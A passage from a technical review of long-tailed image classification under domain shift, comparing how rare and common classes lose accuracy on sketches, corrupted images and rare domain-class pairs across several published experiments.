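Here x is an image, x′ is the same image after a random transformation, and P(j|x) is the model's probability for class j. The sum runs over all classes, and E is the average over images and transformations. A value of 0 means complete invariance. With two classes, a model that assigns the correct class a probability of 90% before a rotation and 85% after it has a divergence of 0.01. If the probability falls to 50% instead, the divergence is 0.37.

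Zhou and colleagues calculated eKLD for each class on held-out images. For both a ResNet and a simpler network, it was higher for smaller classes in all three variants, so the networks were less invariant on those classes.

The trend also persisted with delayed resampling, which trains normally at first and then shows the network all classes equally often. Resampling generally lowered eKLD for classes of a given size but did not remove the difference between large and small classes. For a class with five images, resampling only repeats those images at the same five angles.

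The smaller classes had both fewer original characters and fewer transformations. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues built another version in which every class started from five original images and the larger classes differed only in having more transformations of their five. The same trend appeared, so the variety of transformations matters even when the number of originals is equal.

Frequency bias could still explain part of the effect, because the larger classes in this control also had more training images. In the earlier example with 100 deer for every cat, weakening the evidence from 6 to 4 gives a divergence of about 0.42 for the cat picture and only about 0.0001 for the deer picture. The features change equally in both pictures, but the cat picture starts near the decision threshold. Bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the trend under resampling.

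If small classes lack variety, adding variety should help them. Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model to produce variations of an image without giving it the image's class, so it could learn variations from large classes and apply them to small ones. They used its output to augment the training set, usually only for classes below a chosen size. The table gives balanced accuracy with delayed resampling and cross-entropy.

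| Dataset | Resampling only | With generated variations |
|---|---|---|
| Kuzushiji-49, backgrounds | 42.2 | 50.0 |
| Kuzushiji-49, strokes | 39.5 | 49.2 |
| GTSRB-LT (traffic signs) | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 41.0 | 42.7 |
| TinyImageNet-LT | 17.0 | 17.4 |

On the character datasets, the generated images also made invariance more even across classes. Invariance improved most for the smallest classes and worsened for the largest, which already had enough real variety. Zhou and colleagues reported no rotation result because they knew of no model of this kind that had learned to rotate images. Accuracy on iNaturalist did not improve, perhaps because the generator was too weak to vary images of so many species without blurring the differences between them.

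These gains reflect more than invariance. On the background variant, the generated images did better than augmentation with the true background change, which reached 44.2%, probably because the generator had learned other useful variations too. On CIFAR-100-LT, RandAugment, a standard set of random image changes, reached 45.5%, higher than the generator.

The experiments also used the same kinds of change in training and testing. This mechanism could explain the infrared cat only if the training set contained infrared pictures of deer or other common animals, and the network learned an invariance from them that it failed to apply to cats. If no class had appeared in infrared, there would be no invariance to transfer. An equal loss of recall in large and small classes would then be evidence against this explanation.

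### The domain as a shortcut

If almost all the cat pictures in a training set came from one reserve and almost all the deer pictures from another, the colour of the grass would be enough to tell the two animals apart. A network that relied on it would do well in training but mistake cats at the second reserve for deer.

The Digits-MLT experiment in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* creates this situation with two digit datasets, MNIST-M, which has handwritten digits on colourful backgrounds, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers. The researchers varied how many examples of each digit came from each dataset and trained a network with ERM. They used the same balanced test sets throughout.

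| Training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Balanced in both domains | 90.5% |
| Imbalanced in the same way in both | 57.1% |
| Imbalanced differently in each | 52.3% |

The first row shows that the difference between the collections alone did not prevent high accuracy. When both had the same imbalance, the features of the same digit in the two domains still lay near each other, though closer for common digits than for rare ones. The features of the two domains separated when the imbalances differed. The paper attributes this to the network being able to lower its training loss just by distinguishing the domains.

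Imbalance alone accompanied a drop of 33.4 points, and the mismatch between domains added another 4.8. The mismatch increased the drop even though a digit that is rare in one domain can be common in the other, and so may have more examples in total than when it is rare in both.

To examine the link with features, the researchers trained 20 networks with different settings on each of five combinations of class frequencies. They measured whether images of the same digit from different domains had similar features and whether different digits had dissimilar ones. A score combining the two correlated with test accuracy, with coefficients between 0.77 and 0.95. This supports the idea that good features link a class across domains, though the score also rises when different digits are better separated, which should help any classifier.

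The researchers also measured the distance between the average features of a digit's training images and those of its test images in the same domain. The distance was larger for digits with few training examples in that domain. For the digits 8 and 9, which were rare in MNIST-M, the MNIST-M test average was closer to the same digit's training average in SVHN than to its training average in MNIST-M.

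Some of that distance would arise without any shortcut. The expected squared distance between the average of n random examples and the true average is the total variance divided by n. An average of 5 images is therefore typically 10 times as far from the true average as an average of 500. The measurement shows that the training images of a rare domain-class pair represent it poorly, but doesn't identify the cause.

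The paper's training method, which brings the features of a class together across domains, raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the mismatched case. Examining the errors would test the shortcut more specifically. If a network uses the domain as a clue, it should confuse a rare digit mainly with digits that are common in the same collection. If it mainly confuses digits with similar shapes, regardless of collection, that would count against the shortcut. Digits-MLT tests only domains that occur in training, so it doesn't show how the network would handle digits from a third collection.

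### Too little variety within a class

The images within a class can have a long-tailed distribution too. For example, most pictures of tractors show them in fields and only a few show them on city streets. In *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022) use "attribute" for anything that varies within a class, including colour, pose, lighting and background. They use "generalised long-tailed classification" for learning when both the classes and the attributes within them are imbalanced.

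They split an image into class-specific parts z, such as wheels, and attributes a, such as a field, and write the probability of class k as

P(k | z, a) = [P(z | k) / P(z)] × [P(a | k, z) / P(a | z)] × P(k)

The last factor is the class frequency, which logit adjustment removes. The middle factor is the attribute bias. If fields appear in 60% of tractor pictures but in 20% of pictures of all wheeled vehicles, a field makes "tractor" three times as probable. The model may then mistake a harvester in a field for a tractor, especially if harvesters are rare. It also gives a tractor on a city street a lower score than one in a field.

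Tang and colleagues built two benchmarks, of which ImageNet-GLT is the larger. Its long-tailed training set has 113,000 images in 1,000 classes, with 570 images in the largest class and 4 in the smallest. Since ImageNet has no attribute labels, they used a pretrained network to sort the images of each class into six clusters of similar images. They then defined three protocols:

- Class-wise long tail: train on the long-tailed set and test with balanced classes but the original mix of attributes.
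- Generalised long tail: train on the same set and test with both classes and attributes balanced, using ten images from each cluster.
- Attribute-wise long tail: train on 114 images of every class and test with both balanced.

The class-wise and generalised tests have the same P(Y) but different P(X|Y), so moving from the first to the second is a mild domain shift in the sense used here. The table gives accuracy for a ResNeXt-50 network.

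| Training method | Test attributes | Many | Medium | Few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Original mix | 59.3 | 37.0 | 14.4 | 42.5 |
| ERM | Balanced | 51.0 | 28.5 | 10.3 | 34.8 |
| Logit adjustment | Original mix | 54.6 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 46.5 |
| Logit adjustment | Balanced | 45.9 | 35.2 | 24.1 | 37.8 |
| RandAugment | Original mix | 65.0 | 40.3 | 15.2 | 46.4 |
| RandAugment | Balanced | 56.4 | 31.4 | 10.4 | 38.2 |

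Whether rare classes are more fragile here depends on whether we measure the absolute or relative drop in accuracy. With ERM, accuracy falls by about 8 points on many-shot classes and 4 on few-shot classes. But few-shot accuracy started at only 14.4%, so those classes lose 29% of their correct answers, compared with 14% for many-shot classes. With logit adjustment, few-shot accuracy is much higher in both tests but still falls by about 7 points when the attributes change.

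The attribute-wise protocol removes class imbalance. Even so, ERM scored 57.0% on images from the two most common clusters of each class and 28.1% on images from the two least common. Three methods that rebalance classes scored between 41.3% and 41.7% overall, no better than ERM's 41.7%. Logit adjustment should match ERM here, because it subtracts the same number from every score when classes are equal in size. On the second benchmark, MSCOCO-GLT, both scored 50.2% in this protocol.

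These results show that unusual attributes are hard for a class of any size. This difficulty makes rare classes more fragile only if their images are also less varied, which is likely but not inevitable. For example, ten pictures of a cat from ten reserves may be more varied than 500 pictures of a deer from one camera.

*OFBD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for backgrounds. It separated object features from background features and compared a network trained on a long-tailed set with one trained on the full, balanced dataset. The average background features differed between the two networks more for tail classes than for head classes. As long-tailed training went on, the background increasingly influenced the network's updates, most of all for tail classes.

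One remedy for reliance on backgrounds keeps the part of a training image that shows the object and replaces the rest with part of another image. It also reduces the weight of features that seem to come from the background. On CIFAR-100-LT with a 100:1 imbalance, few-shot accuracy rose from 9.1% to 23.9%, while many-shot accuracy rose only from 65.2% to 65.5%. This fits the idea that the training images of common classes already showed enough different backgrounds. But mixing images can help a network in other ways, and the test images were ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs, not images from a shifted domain. Comparing few-shot recall on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds, with and without the remedy, would test the explanation more directly.

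### What rebalancing can fix

Rebalancing works best against frequency bias, since it changes how readily the model chooses each class, but it can also make the model assign rare labels to more of the wrong images. On the class-wise test, Tang and colleagues found that logit adjustment raised few-shot recall from 14.4% to 31.5% but lowered precision on those classes from 56.7% to 36.0%.

Tang and colleagues' method, invariant feature learning, instead changes the features. It builds a second version of the training set in which the images the model classifies with the least confidence make up most of each class. It then trains the network to give each class similar features in both versions. Few-shot recall rose to only 18.9%, but precision also rose, to 61.9%. Combining the method with logit adjustment gave 29.0% few-shot accuracy on the test with balanced attributes, compared with 24.1%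 for logit adjustment alone and 13.6% for invariant features alone. Bias and poor features therefore seem to be partly separate problems.

Too much rebalancing can also do harm. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combines logit adjustment with an augmentation that places rare objects in contexts from other images. On CIFAR-100-LT, this combination reached 62.4% accuracy on many-shot classes, 26.1% on few-shot classes and 47.2% overall. Adding class-balanced resampling raised few-shot accuracy to 31.4%, but many-shot accuracy fell to 48.7% and overall accuracy to 45.0%.

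The domain shortcut is an intermediate case. Giving every domain-class pair equal weight removes the statistical link between domain and class if every pair has some examples. Weighting cannot help a zero-shot pair, which has no examples to weight. For the other pairs, the effect may still be small, because weighting the loss changes little once a network fits all its training examples, as Menon and colleagues note.

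Fixing weak invariance and narrow variety requires new information about the rare classes, either from pictures taken in more settings or from augmentation that imitates the relevant changes. For the wild cat, 20 pictures from ten reserves would probably help more than 20 from one camera. Showing the network the same dozen pictures more often would add no new settings.

It may be hard to predict which classes will be most fragile under domain shift. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested models such as CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the ImageNet classes. The models listed possible classes for each sketch, and the researchers measured how often the list included the correct one. For each class, this rate was only weakly correlated with accuracy and confidence on ordinary photographs (rank correlations of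 0.06 to 0.19). The experiment did not test the effect of training frequency, but it suggests that finding the fragile classes requires labelled images from the new domain.

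## How do ImageNet-LT models fare on sketches, new photographs and corrupted images?

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet-LT lost 42% to 49% of their accuracy on sketches, 35% to 40% on corrupted photographs and about 13% on newly collected photographs. After ordinary fine-tuning, few-shot classes did far worse on sketches than many-shot classes, but with a lighter method the two groups scored almost the same. It is less clear whether the change of domain itself harms rare classes more, because the answer depends on how one measures the harm.

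### The models and the three test sets

Li and colleagues added a classifier to CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder and initialized the classifier's weights using CLIP's text encoder, so even a class with five photographs started with weights based on its name. They then trained on ImageNet-LT for 20 epochs in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates all the image encoder's parameters. LIFT, the method from *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, updates only a small share of them, which disturbs the features of rare classes less. Both use the logit-adjusted loss, which corrects for class frequency during training.

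They tested the models on three collections that cover the same 1,000 classes:

- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs from a later attempt to reproduce the original ImageNet test set.
- ImageNet-C has the 50,000 original validation photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths.

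Like the original test set, each collection has about the same number of images in every class. Lower accuracy is therefore due almost entirely to lower recall, not to a different mix of classes.

| Method | Test set | Many | Medium | Few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Original | 79.9 | 70.5 | 51.0 | 71.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | Sketch | 42.9 | 35.5 | 21.4 | 36.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | V2 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 45.2 | 62.0 |
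| Full fine-tuning | C | 50.3 | 41.4 | 26.1 | 42.8 |
| LIFT | Original | 79.7 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| LIFT | Sketch | 46.4 | 43.3 | 45.7 | 44.8 |
| LIFT | V2 | 70.4 | 65.9 | 64.7 | 67.5 |
| LIFT | C | 52.6 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 50.0 |

With full fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on sketches is half as high for few-shot classes as for many-shot classes. With LIFT, few-shot accuracy is within a percentage point of many-shot accuracy and higher than medium-shot accuracy.

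The ImageNet-C rows average over 75 corrupted versions of each photograph. Li and colleagues also score each type of corruption by comparing the model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network. LIFT does better than full fine-tuning on 14 of the 15 types and slightly worse on elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the picture. These scores combine all the classes, so they can't show whether fog, for example, reduces accuracy on rare classes more than noise does.

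ImageNet-LT contains no sketches, but CLIP's pretraining images came from the web and probably included many, so sketches may not be a new domain for models built on CLIP. A network trained only on ImageNet-LT might lose far more accuracy on them.

### Do rare classes lose more?

The table below gives three measures of the fall in accuracy from the original test set. Each cell lists the values for the many-, medium- and few-shot groups, in that order.

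| Method | Test set | Points lost | Share kept (%) | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Sketch | 37.0 / 35.0 / 29.6 | 54 / 50 / 42 | 1.67 / 1.47 / 1.34 |
| Full fine-tuning | V2 | 9.8 / 10.3 / 5.8 | 88 / 85 / 89 | 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.23 |
| Full fine-tuning | C | 29.6 / 29.1 / 24.9 | 63 / 59 / 51 | 1.37 / 1.22 / 1.08 |
| LIFT | Sketch | 33.3 / 32.9 / 27.1 | 58 / 57 / 63 | 1.51 / 1.43 / 1.16 |
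| LIFT | V2 | 9.3 / 10.3 / 8.1 | 88 / 86 / 89 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.38 |
| LIFT | C | 27.1 / 27.5 / 25.5 | 66 / 64 / 65 | 1.26 / 1.22 / 1.09 |

Points lost is the old accuracy minus the new one, which is the number of additional errors the model makes per 100 images. On sketches, the fully fine-tuned model makes 37 more errors per 100 images for many-shot classes and about 30 more for few-shot classes. But a group that starts at 51% can lose at most 51 points, so this measure tends to make weak groups look robust.

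The share kept is the new accuracy divided by the old one, so it measures how much of the model's earlier success on these classes remains. By this measure the few-shot classes do worse, keeping 42% of their accuracy on sketches while the many-shot classes keep 54%. Someone who relied on the model to find a rare object would notice this relative loss more than the difference in points.

The ratio also has a weakness, because the same results make few-shot classes look more fragile than many-shot classes if one divides accuracies, but less fragile if one divides error rates. The error rate rises from 20.1% to 57.1% on many-shot classes, a factor of 2.8, and from 49.0% to 78.6% on few-shot classes, a factor of 1.6.

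Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of a correct answer are the accuracy divided by the error rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln [accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)]

The change in log-odds is the same size whether it is calculated from correct answers or errors; only the sign differs. For many-shot classes, the odds of a correct answer fall from about 4:1 on photographs to 0.75:1 on sketches. That is a factor of 5.3, or a loss of 1.67 in log-odds (ln 5.3). For few-shot classes, the odds fall from 1.04:1 to 0.27:1, a factor of 3.8 and a loss of 1.34.

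This measure shows whether the shift affects one group more strongly than the other, after allowing for their different starting points. It assumes that an equally strong shift would divide both groups' odds by the same number. If the few-shot classes had lost 1.67, as the many-shot classes did, their accuracy on sketches would have been 16.4% instead of the observed 21.4%.

The few-shot classes lose the fewest points and the least log-odds in all six rows of the table. They look more fragile only when measured by the share of their accuracy they keep, and clearly so only for full fine-tuning on sketches and corrupted photographs. On V2, they keep as large a share as the many-shot classes. With LIFT, they keep the largest share of any group on sketches.

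The V2 figures for rare classes are also less certain than the others. V2 has about 1,360 photographs of the 136 few-shot classes, so an accuracy of 45.2% could shift by about 2.6 points either way depending on which photographs happened to be included. The share of accuracy kept could therefore be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Sketch has about five times as many images of these classes, and its margin is about one point.

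The fully fine-tuned model clearly has low accuracy on rare classes in sketches, but whether the shift lowers accuracy more on rare classes than on common ones depends on the measure used. The model misclassified 49% of few-shot photographs in the original test set and 78.6% of few-shot sketches, so more than three fifths of its error rate on few-shot sketches was present before the domain changed. For many-shot classes, the corresponding share is about one third.

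If rare classes were weak from the start, better training on ordinary photographs of them might also help a great deal with sketches. If the shift had harmed rare classes more than common ones, a remedy would have to address whatever makes sketches different.

### What the overall scores miss

On sketches, LIFT beats full fine-tuning by 8.4 points overall. This average combines a lead of 3.5 points on many-shot classes, 7.8 on medium-shot classes and 24.3 on few-shot classes. Li and colleagues count classes with exactly 100 training images as medium-shot, which gives groups of 385, 479 and 136 classes, so the sum is

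0.385 × 3.5 + 0.479 × 7.8 + 0.136 × 24.3 = 8.4

The few-shot classes make up less than a seventh of the total but contribute 3.3 points of LIFT's 8.4-point gain in overall accuracy. The overall scores don't show that LIFT more than doubles accuracy on rare classes but hardly changes it on common ones.

The group scores on sketches can also mislead unless they are compared with those on the original photographs. LIFT led by 24.3 points on few-shot classes in sketches, but it already led by 21.8 points on photographs, so most of that lead is not due to the change to sketches. On many-shot classes, LIFT was 0.2 points behind on photographs but 3.5 points ahead on sketches.

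LIFT's overall lead grows from 5.6 points on photographs to 8.4 on sketches. Of the extra 2.8 points, about 1.4 come from many-shot classes, 1.0 from medium-shot classes and 0.3 from few-shot classes. Light fine-tuning seems to help with sketches in all three groups, and separately to help with rare classes in every domain. These two effects can only be distinguished with group scores for both domains.

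### What Focal-SAM adds for each group

Li and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to test Focal-SAM, their variant of SAM that penalises sharpness more for rarer classes. The penalty gives each class a weight:

weight of class c = (1 − share of c in the training set)^γ

A larger γ moves more of the penalty towards rare classes. γ has to be large to make much difference, because even the largest of ImageNet-LT's 1,000 classes has only 1.1% of the images. If γ is 1, the largest class has a weight of 0.99 and the rarest almost exactly 1. If γ is 100, the weights are about 0.33 and 1.

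The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, when Focal-SAM is added to each method.

| Method | Test set | Many | Medium | Few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Original | +0.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 | +2.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | Sketch | +2.6 | +5.7 | +5.9 | +4.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | V2 | +1.7 | +3.4 | +3.6 | +2.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | C | +2.3 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| LIFT | Original | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
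| LIFT | Sketch | +0.5 | +1.4 | +3.7 | +1.4 |
| LIFT | V2 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| LIFT | C | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.5 | +1.1 |

According to the paper's text, the overall gains on shifted test sets are about 0.5 to 4.3 points, but its table implies a gain of 4.6 points on sketches.

With full fine-tuning, Focal-SAM improves accuracy about equally on few-shot and medium-shot classes, and less on many-shot classes. On sketches, it raises few-shot accuracy from 21.4% to 27.3%, and the share of few-shot accuracy that the model keeps under the shift from 42% to 50%. LIFT without Focal-SAM reaches a much higher few-shot accuracy on sketches, 45.7%. Changing fewer parameters, as LIFT does, therefore helped rare classes much more than Focal-SAM's sharpness penalty did.

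With LIFT, Focal-SAM improves accuracy so little on the original photographs that a test on those alone would give little reason to use it. Few-shot accuracy rises by 0.8 points there but by 3.7 on sketches. On ImageNet-V2, overall accuracy rises by 0.5 points, although many-shot accuracy falls slightly.

Some of these gains come from ordinary SAM, which penalises sharpness without weighting the classes. With full fine-tuning, SAM raises few-shot accuracy on sketches by 4.7 points, compared with 5.9 for Focal-SAM. With LIFT, SAM raises it by only 0.7 points, compared with 3.7 for Focal-SAM, so the class weights appear to matter more with LIFT. Focal-SAM takes about 50% longer to train than SAM because it calculates gradients three times per step instead of twice.

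Li and colleagues give one value for each result, without a range over repeated training runs. Few-shot scores can vary a lot between runs. *From Perturbation Correction to Geometry-Aware Sampling* (2026), which presents a related method, reports 36.26 ± 2.83% on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT for a ResNet-50, and 54.57 ± 0.05% overall. Scores for a fine-tuned CLIP may vary less, but the smaller gains in the table would be more convincing if they held up over several runs.

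### Effective robustness

Researchers who compare whole models also have to allow for different starting accuracies. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5.

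To find out what fall one should expect, they evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. For the 78 models with standard training, they plotted accuracy on the original test set against accuracy on a shifted one, with both axes on a log-odds scale. On V2 the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. Effective robustness is a model's distance above that line, converted back to accuracy:

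effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy predicted from the original test

If the line predicts 72% and the model reaches 75%, its effective robustness is 3 points. A model with an effective robustness of 0 loses as much accuracy as standard models that start at the same level, which can be a lot.

Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy from adding a technique to a model. The Focal-SAM gains on the shifted test sets are relative robustness. A useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness, because a model can move above the line just by becoming less accurate on the original test. Few of the 204 models achieved both. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always work.

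The slope of the line affects how one should read the log-odds in Li and colleagues' results. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fitted a line to the average accuracy over several shifted ImageNet test sets, using the models of Taori and colleagues:

log-odds after the shift = 0.76 × original log-odds − 1.49

Since the slope is below 1, models that start with higher accuracy tend to lose more log-odds. In the fully fine-tuned model, many-shot classes start 1.34 log-odds above few-shot classes. If the same slope applied to groups of classes, the many-shot classes would lose 0.24 × 1.34, or about 0.32, more than the few-shot classes. On sketches they lose 0.33 more. The few-shot classes may therefore look more robust only because they start with lower accuracy.

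For LIFT, the same calculation predicts a difference of 0.09, but the actual difference is about 0.35. Its few-shot classes do better on sketches than their starting accuracy would suggest. Both calculations use a slope that describes differences between models and is averaged over several kinds of shift. The slope for groups of classes on sketches could be quite different.

According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), training on a random subset of the same data changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. By analogy, rare classes might sit lower on the same line as common classes. However, a random subset reduces all classes in roughly the same proportion, while ImageNet-LT reduces some far more than others. Rare classes may also lose variety that matters more in a new domain.

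Pretraining also makes robustness harder to measure. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) argues that effective robustness can mislead when models learned from different data, because a single original test set may suit some of them better than others. It proposes predicting accuracy under shift from several test sets, each close to the training data of some of the models. This shrinks the apparent advantage of models like CLIP. A baseline that uses only ImageNet photographs would probably also exaggerate the robustness of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet-LT.

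No published study appears to have calculated effective robustness by shot group. Li and colleagues' results could not supply the baseline, because they cover only ten closely related CLIP models. A better baseline for the few-shot group would come from many models trained on the full, balanced ImageNet and scored on the same 136 classes before and after the shift. It would also account for any extra difficulty in drawing or recognising those classes. If models trained on ImageNet-LT then fell below this baseline, scarce training data would be a likely reason.

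### How other results compare

The closest comparison is the ImageNet-GLT experiment by Tang and colleagues, which balanced the attributes of the test images. With ERM, the percentage points lost and the share of accuracy kept lead to different conclusions, in the same way as for full fine-tuning on sketches. But in log-odds, the few-shot classes lost slightly more than the many-shot classes (0.38 against 0.34).

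The pattern was similar with logit adjustment (0.37 and 0.35) and with RIDE, which combines several networks (0.39 and 0.36). These differences are inconclusive. Judging by how the group scores combine into the overall score, the few-shot group has about 9,000 test images, so a difference of 0.04 could easily arise by chance. The methods also share the same test images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. At most, the experiment suggests that the smaller log-odds loss of rare classes in the CLIP results isn't a general rule. Tang and colleagues' shift was also much milder than a change from photographs to sketches.

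Other studies combine long-tailed training with domain shift but report averages. In *Tackling Long-Tailed Category Distribution Under Domain Shifts*, Gu, Guo and colleagues (2022) created ImageNet-LTS by redrawing ImageNet-LT photographs in four artistic styles, including those of Van Gogh and Japanese ukiyo-e prints. They trained a ResNet-10 on four of the five resulting domains and tested it on the fifth. Their method raised accuracy on the unseen domain from 14.7% to 17.5%, averaged over the five choices of test domain. Their main results don't divide this gain by shot group, so it could have come mostly from common or rare classes.

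Some recent papers test domain shift and class imbalance separately. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) trains on the full ImageNet to test on sketches and other shifted images, and uses ImageNet-LT to test class imbalance. *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning for Long-Tailed Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise trains on the original ImageNet before testing on ImageNet-V2, sketches and two other shifted sets. Neither paper's results on shifted images measure accuracy on classes that were rare in fine-tuning.

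Results for individual classes can show whether a shift affects a few classes or most of them, even without training counts. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) compared video frames with the nearby frames that a classifier found hardest. On one dataset with 30 classes, a ResNet-152 lost 14.4 points overall and the median loss per class was 14.0, so the loss was widespread. On a second dataset, the overall loss was 8.9 points and the median was 6.7, which suggests that some classes lost much more than others. Neither result shows whether the classes that lost the most were the rare ones.

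The method from *From Perturbation Correction to Geometry-Aware Sampling* would be useful to test next. It adjusts how often it samples each class during training, based on the class's frequency and sharpness. With full fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet-LT, it raised few-shot accuracy on ordinary photographs from 51.0% to 64.9% and barely changed many-shot accuracy.

The three measures give different predictions for that model on sketches. If its few-shot classes lost as many points as in Li and colleagues' full fine-tuning, they would reach 35.3%. If they kept the same share of their accuracy, they would reach 27.2%, and if their log-odds fell by the same amount, 32.6%. For LIFT, the same calculations would have given 43.2%, 30.5% and 41.2%, all below the 45.7% that Li and colleagues measured, so accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to accuracy on sketches in that case.

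## What happens when a class is common in one domain and rare in another?

A classifier can often recognise a class in a domain where it has few examples, because it has learned the class from other domains. How well this works differs greatly between datasets. On a benchmark of wildlife-camera pictures, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) reaches 66% accuracy on species with few training pictures at a camera location and 14% on species with none there. On a benchmark of seven kinds of object in four artistic styles, accuracy is as high for object-style pairs with little data as for the rest. Average accuracy hides these differences, and ranking training methods by it can give the wrong order for someone who cares about rare class-domain pairs.

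### Counting examples for each domain-class pair

Suppose a training set has 12 pictures of the wild cat from the first reserve and 400 from the second. With 412 pictures in total, the cat is a many-shot class, but only 12 of them show it in the first reserve's vegetation. In *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond*, Yuzhe Yang, Hao Wang and Dina Katabi therefore count examples for each domain-class pair. The cat and the first reserve form a few-shot pair, while the cat and the second reserve form a many-shot pair. The first pair would be zero-shot if the training set had no cat pictures from that reserve.

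Yang and colleagues call the task multi-domain long-tailed recognition (MDLT). A model learns from several domains, each with its own class imbalance, and has to recognise every class in every domain. They adapted five existing image collections for the task and list the details in an appendix.

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Training images per pair | Test images per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
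| VLCS-MLT | 4 photograph collections | 5 | 0 to 1,454 | up to 30 |
| PACS-MLT | 4 artistic styles | 7 | 5 to 741 | 50 |
| OfficeHome-MLT | 4 image styles | 65 | 0 to 84 | 10 |
| TerraInc-MLT | 4 camera locations | 10 | 0 to 4,455 | up to 20 |
| DomainNet-MLT | 6 image styles | 345 | 0 to 778 | up to 40 |

The usual thresholds of 20 and 100 images apply to three of the benchmarks. On OfficeHome-MLT, pairs with over 60 images count as many-shot, since no pair has more than 84. On TerraInc-MLT, the boundary between few-shot and medium-shot is 25 images.

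Yang and colleagues set aside the validation and test images first and used the rest for training. On TerraInc-MLT, they set aside 10 validation and 20 test images per domain-class pair, so a pair with 42 images has 12 left for training and a pair with 30 has none. Every zero-shot pair with a score must have had some images, all of which went into the validation and test sets. These pairs are therefore rare combinations that do occur, such as a species that a camera photographed a few times.

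The test sets give each class-domain pair about the same number of images, so a rare pair counts as much as a common one. All the test domains also occur in training. The benchmarks therefore measure whether a model can recognise a cat at a reserve whose training images show deer, but not how it would do at a reserve absent from training, where every pair would be zero-shot.

### Why rare pairs do well on some benchmarks

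Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each benchmark. The table shows its accuracy with ERM, averaged over three runs. The overall average gives each domain equal weight. A dash means the benchmark has no pairs in that group.

| Benchmark | Average | Many | Medium | Few | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS-MLT | 76.3 | 84.6 | 76.6 | – | 32.9 |
| PACS-MLT | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 98.0 | – |
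| OfficeHome-MLT | 80.7 | 87.8 | 81.0 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| TerraInc-MLT | 75.3 | 85.6 | 69.6 | 66.1 | 14.4 |
| DomainNet-MLT | 58.6 | 66.0 | 56.1 | 35.9 | 27.6 |

On PACS-MLT, few-shot pairs have no deficit, probably in part because the task is easy. The network has to choose among only seven classes, such as dog, guitar and house, and it had already learned to tell many objects apart during pretraining. Most classes also have hundreds of images in the other styles. DomainNet-MLT has 345 classes, many of which look alike, so a slightly wrong feature is more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

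The PACS-MLT result is also weak evidence. The published few-shot scores are all consistent with there being only one few-shot pair, tested on 50 images. That pair would have to be the one with five training images. Five images were enough for that pair, but another pair could have turned out differently. The zero-shot score on OfficeHome-MLT is likewise consistent with only two pairs, each tested on ten images, so we can't conclude from it that zero-shot pairs do as well as few-shot pairs there.

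The few-shot deficits on the other benchmarks can have causes besides scarce data, because nobody assigned the rare pairs at random. On OfficeHome-MLT, most classes in the Art domain are few-shot, and Art also has the lowest accuracy of the four domains, at 71.3%. If art pictures are harder to recognise than product photographs, part of the gap between many-shot and few-shot pairs comes from the style. Scarcity probably matters too, since Art is not the hardest domain when models train without any pictures from the test domain. In that setting, ERM scores 61.3% on Art and 52.4% on Clipart. Digits-MLT separates the two causes better because the researchers chose the number of images per pair.

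Zero-shot pairs do worst on TerraInc-MLT, where their accuracy of 14.4% is little better than guessing among ten species. A fixed camera takes all its pictures against the same background, which makes the location easy to recognise. If a location has no training pictures of a species, the network can lower its training loss by never predicting that species there.

One comparison supports this explanation. When ERM trains on three of the locations and is tested on the fourth, it reaches 46.1%, which is higher than the score of a model trained on pictures from that location when it is tested on the species missing from them. But the two tests contain different animals. The first uses each location's usual mix, in which common species dominate, and the second uses only species that are rare at the location. A fairer check would remove all pictures of a location from training and measure recall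 again on the same zero-shot pairs. If recall rose, the network must have learned from the location's other pictures that these species don't occur there.

### Methods with similar averages

The next table compares training methods on the two benchmarks with the clearest differences between groups.

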